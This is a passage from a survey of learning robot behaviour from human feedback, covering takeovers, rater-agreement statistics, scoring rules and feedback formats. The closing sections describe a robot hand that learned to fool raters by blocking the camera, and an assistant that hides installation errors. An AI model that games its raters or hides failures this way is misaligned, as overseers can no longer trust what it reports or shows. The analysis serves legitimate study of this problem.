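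When people take over a real robot, they may not demonstrate the best action. Someone who sees a gripper about to hit a bell from the side may just pull it away. In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot learns to move closer to the human action than to the one it had planned, while also learning from trial and error. A second network, the gate, adjusts how strongly this preference counts in each situation. It gives the preference more weight when the human action has a higher predicted value than the robot's current choice. If the two values are equal, the gate's target is 0.5, so the preference weakens as the robot's choices approach the human's in value, but doesn't disappear.

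| Method | Pressing a bell | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

SiLRI is the most useful comparison for OHP-RL because it combines trial and error with imitation of the takeovers. In the main sandbag test, operators moved the robot close to a good path, and the two methods had almost equal success rates. In a second test, operators only moved the robot to a safe area, which didn't necessarily bring it closer to its goal. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. This result comes from a single task, but it is direct evidence that learners depend less on the quality of the correction when they treat a takeover as a preference, as OHP-RL does.

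Preferences alone weren't enough here either. When Mo and colleagues removed trial and error, success on the bell task fell from 100% to 34%.

HIL-SERL succeeded every time in its developers' tests, but only 58% of the time on average in the PACT study and 16% with the sandbag. The later studies used other tasks, robots and operators, and researchers usually know how to get the best out of their own method. The results show that HIL-SERL doesn't always reach a 100% success rate, but how much each newer method improves on it is less certain.

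### Taking over before the mistake

Showing operators what a robot is about to do can help them take over earlier. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave operators a headset that draws a robot arm's planned movements in the space around it. The plan covers the next 1.5 seconds and updates every half-second. If the gripper is about to move towards a cooking pot without the carrot it should have picked up, the operator can see this and take over before it happens.

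The robot keeps making plans while the operator is in control, and the headset keeps displaying them. The operator hands back control when a plan looks right. The method treats each earlier plan as rejected and pairs it with what the robot did over the following 1.5 seconds, starting from the same position. For example, a two-second takeover that begins with a new plan covers four plans. The operator accepts the last one, which leaves three comparisons. Unlike Cai and colleagues' method, this one doesn't require assuming that a correction would also suit a later position.

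Jiang and colleagues tested the method on four real tasks with five correction episodes in each condition. With one type of policy, average success was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a vision-language-action model, the averages were 76.9% and 57.8%. These figures combine the effects of earlier takeovers and of learning from rejected plans.

In successful episodes, policies that learned from early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as policies that learned from late ones. A person who takes over late spends much of the demonstration undoing a mistake, and a robot that copies this may make the same recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong.

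The preview helps only with errors that are visible in the planned movement. An operator can see that a gripper will miss a carrot, but not that its grip will be too weak. A 1.5-second plan also can't show that the robot is putting a pot where it will later block a drawer.

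## How far raters agree about behaviour and about text

Two operators watching the same robot may take over at different moments, and sometimes only one of them would take over. Marks, comparisons and success labels also depend on who gives them. If raters often disagree, a reward model learns partly from the habits of its particular raters, and a difference between two agents' success rates may come from the raters instead of the agents.

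### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. If each rater labels a random 90% of episodes successful without watching them, both say "success" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of episodes and both say "failure" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree 82% of the time by chance.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

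κ is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. If two raters agree on 88% of episodes and would agree on 82% by chance, κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. When raters compare two text answers shown in random order, each picks the first answer about half the time, so chance agreement is only 50%. Observed agreement of 73% then gives a κ of 0.46, which is higher than for the episodes even though the text raters agree less often.

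Kappa depends on the share of episodes that succeed as well as on the raters' accuracy. If two raters each judge 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of episodes whatever the share of successes, because both are right in 81% and both are wrong in 1%. But kappa is 0.64 when half the episodes are successes and 0.39 when 90% are. Equally accurate raters can therefore look less reliable because the agent has improved.

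Some studies report how many individual labels match the majority verdict, which gives a higher figure than comparing raters with one another. When three raters split two to one, two of the three labels match the majority (67%), but only one of the three possible pairs of raters agrees (33%). With two or three raters per episode,

pairwise agreement = 2 × (share of labels matching the majority) − 1

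so a 90% match with the majority means that two raters agree 80% of the time.

### Did the agent succeed?

For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind's team collected several success labels for some episodes in the Playroom, the predecessor of the Playhouse. When one person carried out another's request, 87.6% of labels matched the majority. If each episode had three raters, that would mean two raters agreed about 75% of the time. Raters also judged whether the person making the request followed a prompt and referred to things that were in the room, and 91.9% of those labels matched the majority. Results for agents were similar.

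Correcting these figures for chance would require knowing how often individual raters said "success" in the same episodes. Success was so common that, according to the paper, a program calling every human instruction-following episode a success would be right 93% of the time. That figure and the 88% match may not cover the same episodes, but 88% is not impressive by itself.

Balanced accuracy is more informative here because always answering "success" scores only 50%. Additional human ratings scored 90% on this measure across episodes of people and agents. A network trained on labels of people's episodes scored 82% on new episodes of people and 62% on episodes of the best agent. People were therefore much better than the network at judging agents.

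Raters also came close to 90% balanced accuracy in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, but against a different standard: known answers for reference episodes that the team mixed into the raters' ordinary work. Unlike agreement between raters, a known answer can reveal a mistake that all raters make, provided that whoever wrote the answer didn't make it too.

The team considers the resulting variation in its scores small. But rating errors also shrink the measured differences between agents. If raters judge 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly, an agent that never fails scores 90%, and a true difference of 10 percentage points between two agents is measured as 8.

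The highest raw agreement is in *PROVE* (2026), which tests an automated judge on simulated robots that move around and handle objects. A second rater relabelled 1,000 randomly chosen attempts and matched the first rater on 95.4% of them. If half the attempts were successes, κ would be 0.91, and if 90% were, it would be 0.74. The first rater followed a fixed rule about physical completion and usually looked only at the instruction, the opening scene and the final camera views, replaying the attempt in doubtful cases. Raters can easily agree on such a narrow question, but someone who sees only the beginning and the end can miss a collision in between.

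The automated judge matched the reference labels 96.8% of the time, slightly more often than the second rater matched the first. The two percentages cover different sets of attempts, so they don't establish that the judge is better than people. The evidence that it improves on the simulator's programmed success checks is stronger. The judge and the checks disagreed on 8,677 attempts, and annotators who saw neither verdict agreed with the judge 95% of the time.

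Agreement is harder to check for the marks that trained the Playhouse agent. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows one episode marked by six raters, but episodes had 1.2 raters on average, so at most a fifth of them can have had more than one. Measuring agreement would also require a rule for how close in time two marks must be to count as the same judgement.

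### How well did it move?

Recent studies report high agreement on scores for the quality of a movement, although such scores seem to leave more room for disagreement than success labels. In *BOT-Scale* (2026), eight people scored 800 videos of robot attempts from 1 to 5. The correlation for single raters was 0.82, and the reliability of the eight-person average was about 0.95. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored episodes from 1 to 10. Reliability was 0.88 for one expert and 0.99 for the average of all ten.

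The figures for averages reveal little about individuals. If single raters' scores correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* raters:

reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* is only 0.5, the average of eight raters still has a reliability of 8 × 0.5 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 0.89. A panel can therefore produce a stable average even if its members often disagree. A reward model that learns from one rater per episode doesn't benefit from this averaging, so the single-rater figure matters more for training.

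Even the single-rater figures may overstate agreement, because a sample can include both successes and failures. In the BOT-Scale videos, 63% of attempts succeeded, and the *Eval-Actions* experts were told the outcome of each attempt. Suppose half the episodes are successes, and raters give successes an average score of 8 and failures an average of 3. Within each group, scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. Each group's average is 2.5 points from the overall mean, so the reliability of a single score is 2.5² / (2.5² + 1²) = 0.86, although the raters agree only on the outcome.

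*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) avoids this problem by having two engineers grade only successful attempts, as high, medium or low quality. They reached a κ of 0.85. The researchers had defined the grades for each task with robotics experts beforehand. For moving one object near another, for example, medium quality allowed at most one collision or one drop. Two specialists can evidently apply detailed criteria consistently, but without the criteria they might have preferred different attempts.

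The same win rate can also come from different levels of agreement. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer*, Shi, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to compare pairs of clips of a robot arm. One clip showed the robot steered remotely by a person, and the other showed it following a movement derived from a video of a human hand. Leaving out ties, participants preferred the derived movement 80% of the time. They may all have agreed on every pair, preferring the derived movement in 80% of them. Or every pair may have split them 80 to 20, in which case two participants would agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Shi and colleagues don't report agreement, so either is possible.

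### Agreement about text answers

The classic figures for text come from InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the people who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had labelled none of it, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

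*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) shows why newer agreement figures may not be comparable. It keeps only the three closest grades for each pair of answers, and this kind of filtering creates agreement by itself. If five people tossed coins to choose between two answers, at least three would always make the same choice, so keeping the three closest votes would give 100% agreement. HelpSteer3's six-grade scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Agreement after filtering measures how consistent the training labels are, but it overstates how often two people agree when they read the same answers.

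### Length or embodiment?

Text agents that work over many steps can help to separate the effect of long episodes from the effect of having a body. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, had two annotators independently choose the better of two recorded runs by such agents:

| What the runs tested | Pairs | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 0.86 |
| Coping when the tools are irrelevant or unavailable | 80 | 0.81 |
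| Recovering from errors | 80 | 0.75 |
| Planning a complex task | 80 | 0.71 |

Raters agreed least on planning and error recovery, which include the longer runs, while runs with irrelevant tools tend to be short. But the tasks differ in more than length. For example, raters can usually tell more easily whether an agent refused a dangerous request than whether it planned well.

All four values are higher than InstructGPT's raw figures would be after correction for chance. But the annotators had detailed criteria for each kind of task, and Wang and colleagues had already used language models to discard pairs without a consistent verdict, so the higher values don't mean that long runs are easier to judge than single answers.

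*RoboGaze* (2026) provides more direct evidence about length. Its 914 clips come from world models, which here means networks that generate video of a robot at work. Annotators made two independent passes through each clip, marking when failures occurred and how severe they were.

| Length of clip | Is there a failure? (κ) | Overlap of the marked times | How severe is it? (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 seconds | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
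| 15–40 seconds | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 40–80 seconds | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Over 80 seconds | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The overlap is the time that both annotators marked, divided by the time that at least one of them marked. If one marks seconds 10 to 14 and the other marks seconds 12 to 16, they share two seconds out of six, an overlap of 0.33. The measure for severity, α, equals 1 when the annotators agree perfectly, as κ does.

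All three measures fall as clips get longer, though longer clips may also show harder tasks. *RoboGaze* concludes that annotators agree more about whether something went wrong than about when it happened. That is plausible, but κ and overlap are different scales, so a higher number on one doesn't prove it. Generated videos also contain visual glitches that no real robot would produce.

Long episodes therefore seem to make it harder for raters to agree, whether or not the agent has a body. None of these studies compares text and behaviour under matched conditions. A fair test would give the same raters both kinds of material, with the same answer options, equally detailed criteria and no filtering. The next table puts the existing figures on a common scale as far as possible. This requires assuming three raters per Playroom episode, independent errors in the Playhouse, and a 50% rate of agreement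 by chance for text.

| Judgement | Two raters agree | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Success of a person in the Playroom | About 75% | Unknown |
| Success in the Playhouse test suite | About 82% | 0.39 if 90% succeed, 0.64 if half do |
| Success of a simulated robot in *PROVE* | 95% | 0.74 if 90% succeed, 0.91 if half do |
| Failure in a generated robot video in *RoboGaze* | Unknown | 0.74 |
| Better text answer for InstructGPT | 73–77% | 0.45–0.55 |
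| Better run of a text agent for Wang and colleagues | 86–93% | 0.71–0.86 |

Most of the agreement figures for behaviour are higher than InstructGPT's, but they come from easier judgements. Raters can usually agree on whether a cup is on the table, whereas InstructGPT's raters had to choose between answers that might both have been acceptable. The closest equivalent for a robot is choosing between two successful attempts. Even a single rater can be inconsistent when doing this, as when RoboArena's raters gave two attempts equal scores but preferred one.

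### Why raters disagree

DeepMind reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures and found that in 11 of them the person had succeeded and the rater had made a mistake. Raters miss events when they skip through a recording, lose concentration or can't see what happened. Adding raters helps, because they are unlikely to overlook the same event unless the camera didn't capture it.

Another 15 attempts were ambiguous. Raters disagreed about whether an object was pink or off-white, or about how many objects there were when some were visible only to a player who explored the room. Instructions can also be vague. In the Playroom, people differed over how close an object had to be to count as "near" another. Adding raters would measure this disagreement but not resolve it. Rewording the instruction, or asking the person who gave it what they meant, helps more.

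In the remaining 15 cases that the team attributed to raters, the raters had been too strict. Some failed a row of potted plants because they were lying on their sides, or failed a player for typing an unnecessary message. These raters saw the same events as everyone else and understood the request but set a higher threshold for success. Written criteria can bring such thresholds closer together.

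People can also want different things. One person may prefer a robot that clears the table quickly, and another may prefer one that moves slowly around a sleeping baby. Neither is mistaken. A success label may not show this difference at all, since both robots clear the table.

The pattern of disagreement offers some clues to its cause. Careless mistakes should be scattered, and a rater may correct them on a second viewing. Vague instructions should concentrate disagreement on particular requests. A strict rater fails more episodes than colleagues do across many requests. People with different values should repeatedly take the same sides. Detecting any of these patterns requires several judgements of the same episodes, which most of the Playhouse feedback lacks.

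### Waymo's deductions from ten

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, tried to standardise judgement with a scoring rule. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe a dataset of 4,021 recordings of rare traffic situations, each 20 seconds long. Raters first find the moment at which the car has to make an important decision. A model then proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, software narrows these down to about a dozen, and raters choose three. At least one must be a good choice. Every path starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault:

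| Fault | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Unsafe driving, such as a collision or near miss | 2 |
| Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reacting too late | 2 |
| Unnecessary or excessive braking | 1 |
| Inefficient driving, such as hesitation | 1 |

A path that reacts late and then brakes more than necessary scores 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. When a path has several faults, raters may deduct more to reflect the combined severity of the faults.

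The rule fixes the size of each deduction, but raters still have to decide whether a fault occurred. They may disagree about whether a gap was dangerously small or braking was necessary. They also judge the paths against the recorded movements of other road users, which don't show how those people would have reacted if the car had taken a different path.

Such a rule produces agreement partly by settling questions of value in advance. A path that brakes needlessly and hesitates scores 8, and so does one whose only fault is a near miss, which many people would consider much worse. A collision with no other fault would also score 8, above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. In practice, a collision would often also involve a late reaction or a broken law, and raters could then deduct more.

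Scoring three paths allows for situations in which more than one manoeuvre is acceptable. It also lets the researchers score new driving models without asking raters again. A predicted path that stays close to a rated one gets the same score. Further away, the score falls to

*s* × 0.1^(*d* − 1)

where *s* is the rated path's score and *d* is the distance between the paths divided by the permitted distance. Three seconds ahead, a car travelling at 11 metres a second or more may be one metre to the side. If it is 1.1 metres to the side of a path with a score of 8, it gets 8 × 0.1^0.1, or about 6.4. The calculation uses whichever rated path gives the highest score and averages the results at three and five seconds. The final score can't fall below 4, so it doesn't distinguish a poor path from a disastrous one.

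### Grouping people instead of averaging them

When people want different things, averaging their judgements can produce behaviour that suits nobody. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead sort users into a few groups with similar preferences and train a separate policy for each.

Suppose a clip of a walking robot scores 0.9 for stability, 0.2 for saving energy and 0.5 for a regular gait. Two users call a clip good if their own weighted average of these scores is above 0.5:

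| | Weight on stability | Weight on energy | Weight on gait | Weighted average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.72 | Good |
| User B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Bad |

A single reward model trained on both labels predicts a 50% chance that the clip is good, which matches neither user's label. A separate model for each person would avoid this, but 50 or 100 labels per person are too few to train one reliably. Every additional policy also needs safety checks before release. In the United States, for example, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use require software validation and clinical evaluation.

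The method, called PREC, looks for a compromise between these extremes:

1. A network learns to represent movement from all users' recordings, without using their labels.
2. PREC assigns each user to whichever of a few reward models best predicts that user's labels.
3. It retrains each reward model mainly on the labels of its own users. Everyone else's labels get a small weight, which keeps a model with few users from fitting their mistakes.
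4. It repeats the second and third steps, then trains one policy for each reward model.

In tests on four simulated walking or running robots, PREC formed clearer groups than the alternatives. With five groups, it scored 0.54 for how well the groups were separated, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative. Policies for three or five groups also satisfied users better than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user, both on average and among the least satisfied 30% of users. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human error.

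All 30 users in these tests were programs. Like users A and B, each had fixed weights for three features of the movement. Their standards never changed, whereas real raters' standards can drift within minutes. Every program also used the same threshold of 0.5, so the tests don't show whether PREC would mistake a strict rater for one with different values. Kim and colleagues leave real people's preferences and physical robots to future work.

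## Which kinds of feedback pin down the intended behaviour

Even when raters agree about every clip they watch, their judgements may not determine what a robot should do in a room that none of the clips showed. If all the clips come from a tiled kitchen, the judgements don't show whether the robot may drive over carpet. A reward model trained on them will still assign a score to driving over carpet, and the robot will act on that score.

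### Behaviour that stays as intended

An agent's behaviour is robustly intended if the agent still does what people wanted when conditions differ from those in training. Several kinds of change can expose a failure:

- In a new room, the objects and routes are different.
- With changed dynamics, the same action has a different effect, for example because the floor is wet or the cup is heavier.
- Under hard optimisation, training continues until the agent finds whatever gets the highest score from the reward model, including behaviour that no rater has ever judged.

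Success on the training task doesn't show whether an agent has learned the intended behaviour. The Playhouse agent trained on programmed rewards passed its scripted tests but did poorly on ordinary requests. A reward learned from people can also fit the training data for the wrong reason. If the plate is always to the robot's left during training, a reward for fetching the plate and a reward for turning left give the episodes similar scores, and the difference shows only when somebody moves the plate.

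### How feedback rules out rewards

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, worked out how far each format narrows down the possible rewards. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as metres of carpet crossed, so the robot only has to learn the weights. If Φ lists how much of each feature a trajectory contains and *w* lists the weights, preferring trajectory A to trajectory B implies

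*w* · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0

Each piece of feedback sets a condition on the reward weights and rules out the weights that break it. The share of possible weights that remains measures how ambiguous the reward still is.

Suppose a robot has to reach a door. Each metre of tile carries a penalty of *t* and each metre of carpet a penalty of *c*. The true penalties are 1 and 3, but the robot doesn't have these values.

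| Route | Tile | Carpet | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile | 8 m | 0 m | 8 |
| Mixed | 3 m | 1 m | 6 |
| Carpet | 0 m | 3 m | 9 |

Demonstrating the mixed route implies that it is at least as good as both of the other routes. Carpet therefore costs at most 5 times as much as tile, since 3*t* + *c* ≤ 8*t*, and at least 1.5 times as much, since 3*t* + *c* ≤ 3*c*. A comparison between the mixed route and the tile route would have given only the upper limit.

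Further demonstrations from the same starting point don't narrow the range, because the person always takes the mixed route. But a rater can also compare the tile and carpet routes, which nobody would demonstrate. Preferring the tile route implies 8*t* ≤ 3*c*, which raises the lower limit on *c*/*t* from 1.5 to 2.67. Comparisons therefore narrow the range more slowly than demonstrations, but eventually narrow it further.

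In this analysis, a correction is a comparison between what the robot did and a better attempt from the same starting point. An emergency stop is a comparison between halting and carrying on, so it gives information only about features along that route, such as carpet, and none about features found elsewhere, such as tile.

Larian and colleagues ranked the four formats in a small grid world with two features. Rank 1 leaves the least ambiguity.

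| Feedback | Rank with five queries | Rank with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1 | 3 |
| Comparisons | 2 | 1 |
| Corrections | 3 | 2 |
| Emergency stops | 4 | 4 |

The ranking of feedback types at five queries held for every budget tested, from 1 to 20 queries. By 15 to 20 queries, comparisons were nearly as good as demonstrations, while corrections and stops had levelled off and still left much more ambiguity about the intended behaviour.

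Comparisons do best with unlimited data largely because the analysis lets them pair any two trajectories, while the other formats allow only certain pairs. But people can't always compare any two trajectories, as the Playhouse team found when its episodes had different rooms and requests. The analysis also counts a demonstration and a comparison as one query each, although demonstrating usually takes more skill. A fairer test would give each format the same amount of time.

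### Why more data from one room may not help

After all three comparisons, a metre of carpet could still cost anywhere from 2.67 to 5 times as much as a metre of tile. Suppose the robot settles on 4. It then makes every choice in the first room correctly, but in a second room it has to choose between crossing 7 metres of tile and 2 metres of carpet. The true costs are 7 and 6, so the person wants it to cross the carpet. The robot calculates them as 7 and 8, so it takes the tile. A single comparison of these two routes would have lowered the upper limit to 3.5 and prevented the mistake.

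Larian and colleagues proved that some ambiguity survives any amount of feedback from one environment if another environment allows a contrast that the first one lacks. For example, feedback from a room without carpet can't reveal the penalty for carpet. They also generated 200 random six-cell layouts and assumed that every possible optimal demonstration was available. The range of rewards consistent with those demonstrations was narrow for some layouts and much wider for others.

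They then designed a teaching method that first picks environments with complementary contrasts and then picks the feedback within them. They tested it on 50 grid worlds, holding out ten to measure regret. The method reached zero regret on those ten with each of the four formats, while the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen worlds left substantially more. The teacher already knew the true reward, so the result shows what well-chosen feedback can achieve, but not how a designer should choose it.

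In a set of worlds containing lava, emergency stops did better than their ranking suggests, beating comparisons when the researchers chose feedback at random. Stops cluster just before the agent enters the lava, which was by far the worst thing it could do, whereas two random trajectories seldom differ in how much lava they touch. A stop button may similarly be a good way to teach a household robot about stairs.

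A designer who doesn't know the reward can still look for informative scenes. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does so in four steps:

1. It keeps track of which rewards are plausible, given the person's answers so far.
2. It picks several plausible rewards that differ widely and works out the best path under each.
3. It finds the pair of paths whose comparison should reduce the uncertainty most.
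4. It repeats this in other imagined scenes, for instance with the objects elsewhere on the table, and shows the person the most informative pair.

They tested it with 25 people, who made six comparisons per task with each of three methods. In one task, a robot arm had to carry coffee across a table without passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt. The table shows the median correlation between the learned reward and the intended one.

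| How the system chose its questions | Coffee | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random paths in randomly varied scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Paths based on its current best guess, in one scene | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED was significantly better in every case except against random scenes in the coffee task. Participants also found its questions easier to answer. The methods differed in how they chose paths as well as scenes, so the scenes don't explain the whole gap. In simulations with ten artificial users, accuracy fell or learning slowed when the researchers removed either part of CRED.

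Participants had been told what to prefer, so the study shows that a few well-chosen comparisons can recover a preference that people have clearly in mind. Recovering a preference may be harder when people are still working out what they want.

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a person can correct a robot by pushing its arm or by moving nearby objects, such as a laptop in the arm's way. Moving an object gives the robot a second scene to learn from.

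### What the analysis assumes

The calculation with tile and carpet depends on the right list of features. Suppose the person minds carpet only when the robot's wheels are muddy. With muddy wheels they prefer 8 metres of tile to 3 of carpet, so the penalty per metre must be at least 2.67 times as high for carpet as for tile. With clean wheels they prefer 1 metre of carpet to 2 of tile, so it must be at most twice as high. No pair of penalties satisfies both conditions. A separate feature for muddy carpet would solve the problem, but the designer has to think of it first. A neural network can learn its own features, but the guarantees for a fixed list no longer apply.

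Larian and colleagues also assume a near-perfect teacher and leave noisy human feedback to later work. If the method treats all feedback as certain, one mistake can permanently rule out the truth. For example, someone who demonstrates the tile route in the first room, perhaps out of habit, implies that carpet carries at least 5 times the penalty of tile. Each demonstration implies many conditions, which makes it informative but also means a bad one can do a lot of damage.

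Noise isn't always harmful, though. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula also reveals how close a choice was. The tile and carpet routes differ in cost by 1, so this rater picks tile 73% of the time. The tile and mixed routes differ by 2, so the rater picks the mixed one 88% of the time. With enough choices to measure both percentages, the designer gets two equations:

3*c* − 8*t* = 1 and 5*t* − *c* = 2

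Their only solution is *t* = 1 and *c* = 3, so noisy choices settle what perfect ones left open.

The proof about single environments still applies here. If the first room had no mixed route, only the equation 3*c* − 8*t* = 1 would remain. Costs of *c* = 1 and *t* = 0.25 would fit it just as well, and a robot with those costs would wrongly take the tile in the second room. The method also requires people's errors to follow the formula, but a steady preference for graceful movement, for example, doesn't.

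Finally, the analysis assumes that raters add up rewards, but regret explained choices in the delivery game better. Suppose one robot starts 10 metres from a door and walks straight to it across a tiled floor, while another starts 3 metres away and wanders for 8 metres. A rater who judges decisions prefers the direct robot. A method that adds up penalties then infers that 10*t* ≤ 8*t*, where *t* is the penalty per metre of tile. This can hold only if walking on tile has no penalty or earns a reward. The error arises when the two trajectories start in different places, and comparisons beat corrections in the unlimited-data ranking because they allow such pairs.

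### Six formats with simulated raters

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared feedback formats by training agents on them in ten simulated environments: six with walking, running or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three with cars. A program, rather than human raters, generated all the feedback from the true reward or from trained expert agents.

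| Feedback | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the segment's total reward |
| Comparison | The segment with the higher total |
| Demonstration | An expert agent's segment, which counted as better than random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert agent's better attempt from the same starting point |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
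| Descriptive preference | Which of two such groups had the higher average |

With 10,000 items of each kind of feedback, several formats worked well, and in three environments some produced agents as good as the experts. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, although demonstrations did better in the swimming task. Other formats matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice for training language models.

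The success of descriptions is weak evidence about what to ask people. A program can look up the true average reward for 10,000 groups of situations, but a person would have to put a number on something like "knee bent, leaning forward, pushing off". Each description also gives the reward for almost a single moment, while a comparison gives one answer about two segments of up to 50 steps each. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions from real people would be hard to collect.

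They then added random errors to the underlying rewards, which mostly reversed comparisons between similar segments. With more noise, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward, while those trained on descriptions were less affected. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agents, especially when the feedback was corrections. The researchers suspect that it kept the reward model from relying too much on tiny differences. Real mistakes may do more harm, because the program imitated poor demonstrations only by slightly altering the recorded positions and actions of good ones, whereas a person who drops a cup has to retrieve it before continuing the task.

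Combining feedback formats had mixed results. Averaging all six reward models worked as well as the best single format for one running robot, but no better than the average format for a walking robot. In earlier tests with the running robot, every pair of formats did better than either format alone, unless the pair included corrections. A designer therefore can't assume that adding another format will help.

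How closely a learned reward correlated with the true one didn't predict how well the agent would do. Rewards with a low correlation still trained nearly expert agents for a simulated humanoid, while agents for the four-legged Ant fell short despite a high correlation. This is a reason for caution about the CRED study, which measured people's results only by correlation.

These experiments scored each agent in the same environment where it learned, so they don't test whether it would still behave as intended under other conditions. Metz and colleagues note that their reward models are reliable only for behaviour similar to the recordings, which leaves open how their agents would behave in a different room or under harder optimisation.

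### Comparisons between formats with real people

Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) observed in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* that researchers had proposed many kinds of feedback but seldom discussed how they compare or how to choose between them. Later experiments with people have only partly filled this gap.

Feedback formats are hard to compare because each tends to come with its own learning method. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues had people teach a real robot a movement, either by giving single attempts star ratings or by choosing the better of two. Each format had its own optimisation algorithm, so the experiment compares two complete teaching systems. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), people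 taught a robot arm three tasks using a mixture of formats. The study compared four learning algorithms and wasn't designed to rank the formats. The driving experiments with late takeovers tested clip comparisons only as an addition to takeovers, so they don't rank the two formats either.

Feedback formats also differ significantly in mental load and ease of use, as Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) found in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*. A format that is efficient per answer may lose its advantage if people tire of it or answer carelessly.

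Researchers still disagree about how far simulated raters can stand in for people. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, agents trained on eight people's ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which human and simulated labels often disagreed. Yuan and colleagues also built a platform for five kinds of feedback and collected crowdsourced datasets covering 30 tasks. Agents trained on this feedback were competitive with agents trained on carefully written rewards. Human and simulated labels can often disagree yet train agents about equally well if most of the disagreements are random and average out.

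There seems to be no study in which people gave feedback in each main format for the same length of time and researchers then tested the trained agents in new rooms. Such a study would also have to keep the learning method as similar as possible across formats.

### When the rater can't see what happened

More rooms and better questions don't help if the rater misjudges what the robot did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball while raters watched through a single camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only seemed to be holding the ball, and raters approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

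A simple calculation shows why training favours this trick. Suppose holding the ball is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. A genuine attempt succeeds half the time, and the rater can easily see a miss. When the hand seems to hold the ball, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that it does.

| Behaviour | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to grasp the ball | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
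| Blocking the camera's view | 0 | 0.8 |

More comparisons only give the reward model more evidence that blocking the view is better. A more suspicious rater doesn't help either. If the rater thinks there is only a 20% chance that the grasp is real, the values fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and blocking the view still scores higher. The white lines worked because they made a real grasp look different from a fake one.

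Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this problem formally. In their model, raters see only part of what happens, form a belief about the rest and choose the option that seems better on average. Ordinary training then rewards whatever looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues compare the resulting policy with one that is truly best and define two failures:

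- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent's behaviour looks better to raters, and they overestimate it more. The robot hand is an example.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the agent less, but the agent achieves less. A robot might hold every clean plate up to the camera before putting it away, and so finish half as many.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Lang and colleagues proved that if the same situation always looks the same to the rater, and the policies that look best differ from the ones that are best, each policy that looks best shows at least one of these failures.

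Their examples concern a software assistant, which in one case can hide the error message from a failed installation. If raters tend to assume that a log with no message means nothing went wrong, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. Being suspicious of such a log does help here, because a successful installation leaves a message.

### Taking the rater's beliefs into account

If a designer knew what raters believed, the learning method could allow for it. Lang and colleagues showed that this sometimes identifies the right behaviour and sometimes can't, even with unlimited comparisons. In the robot-hand example, the rater's choices reveal only the average value of what the picture might show:

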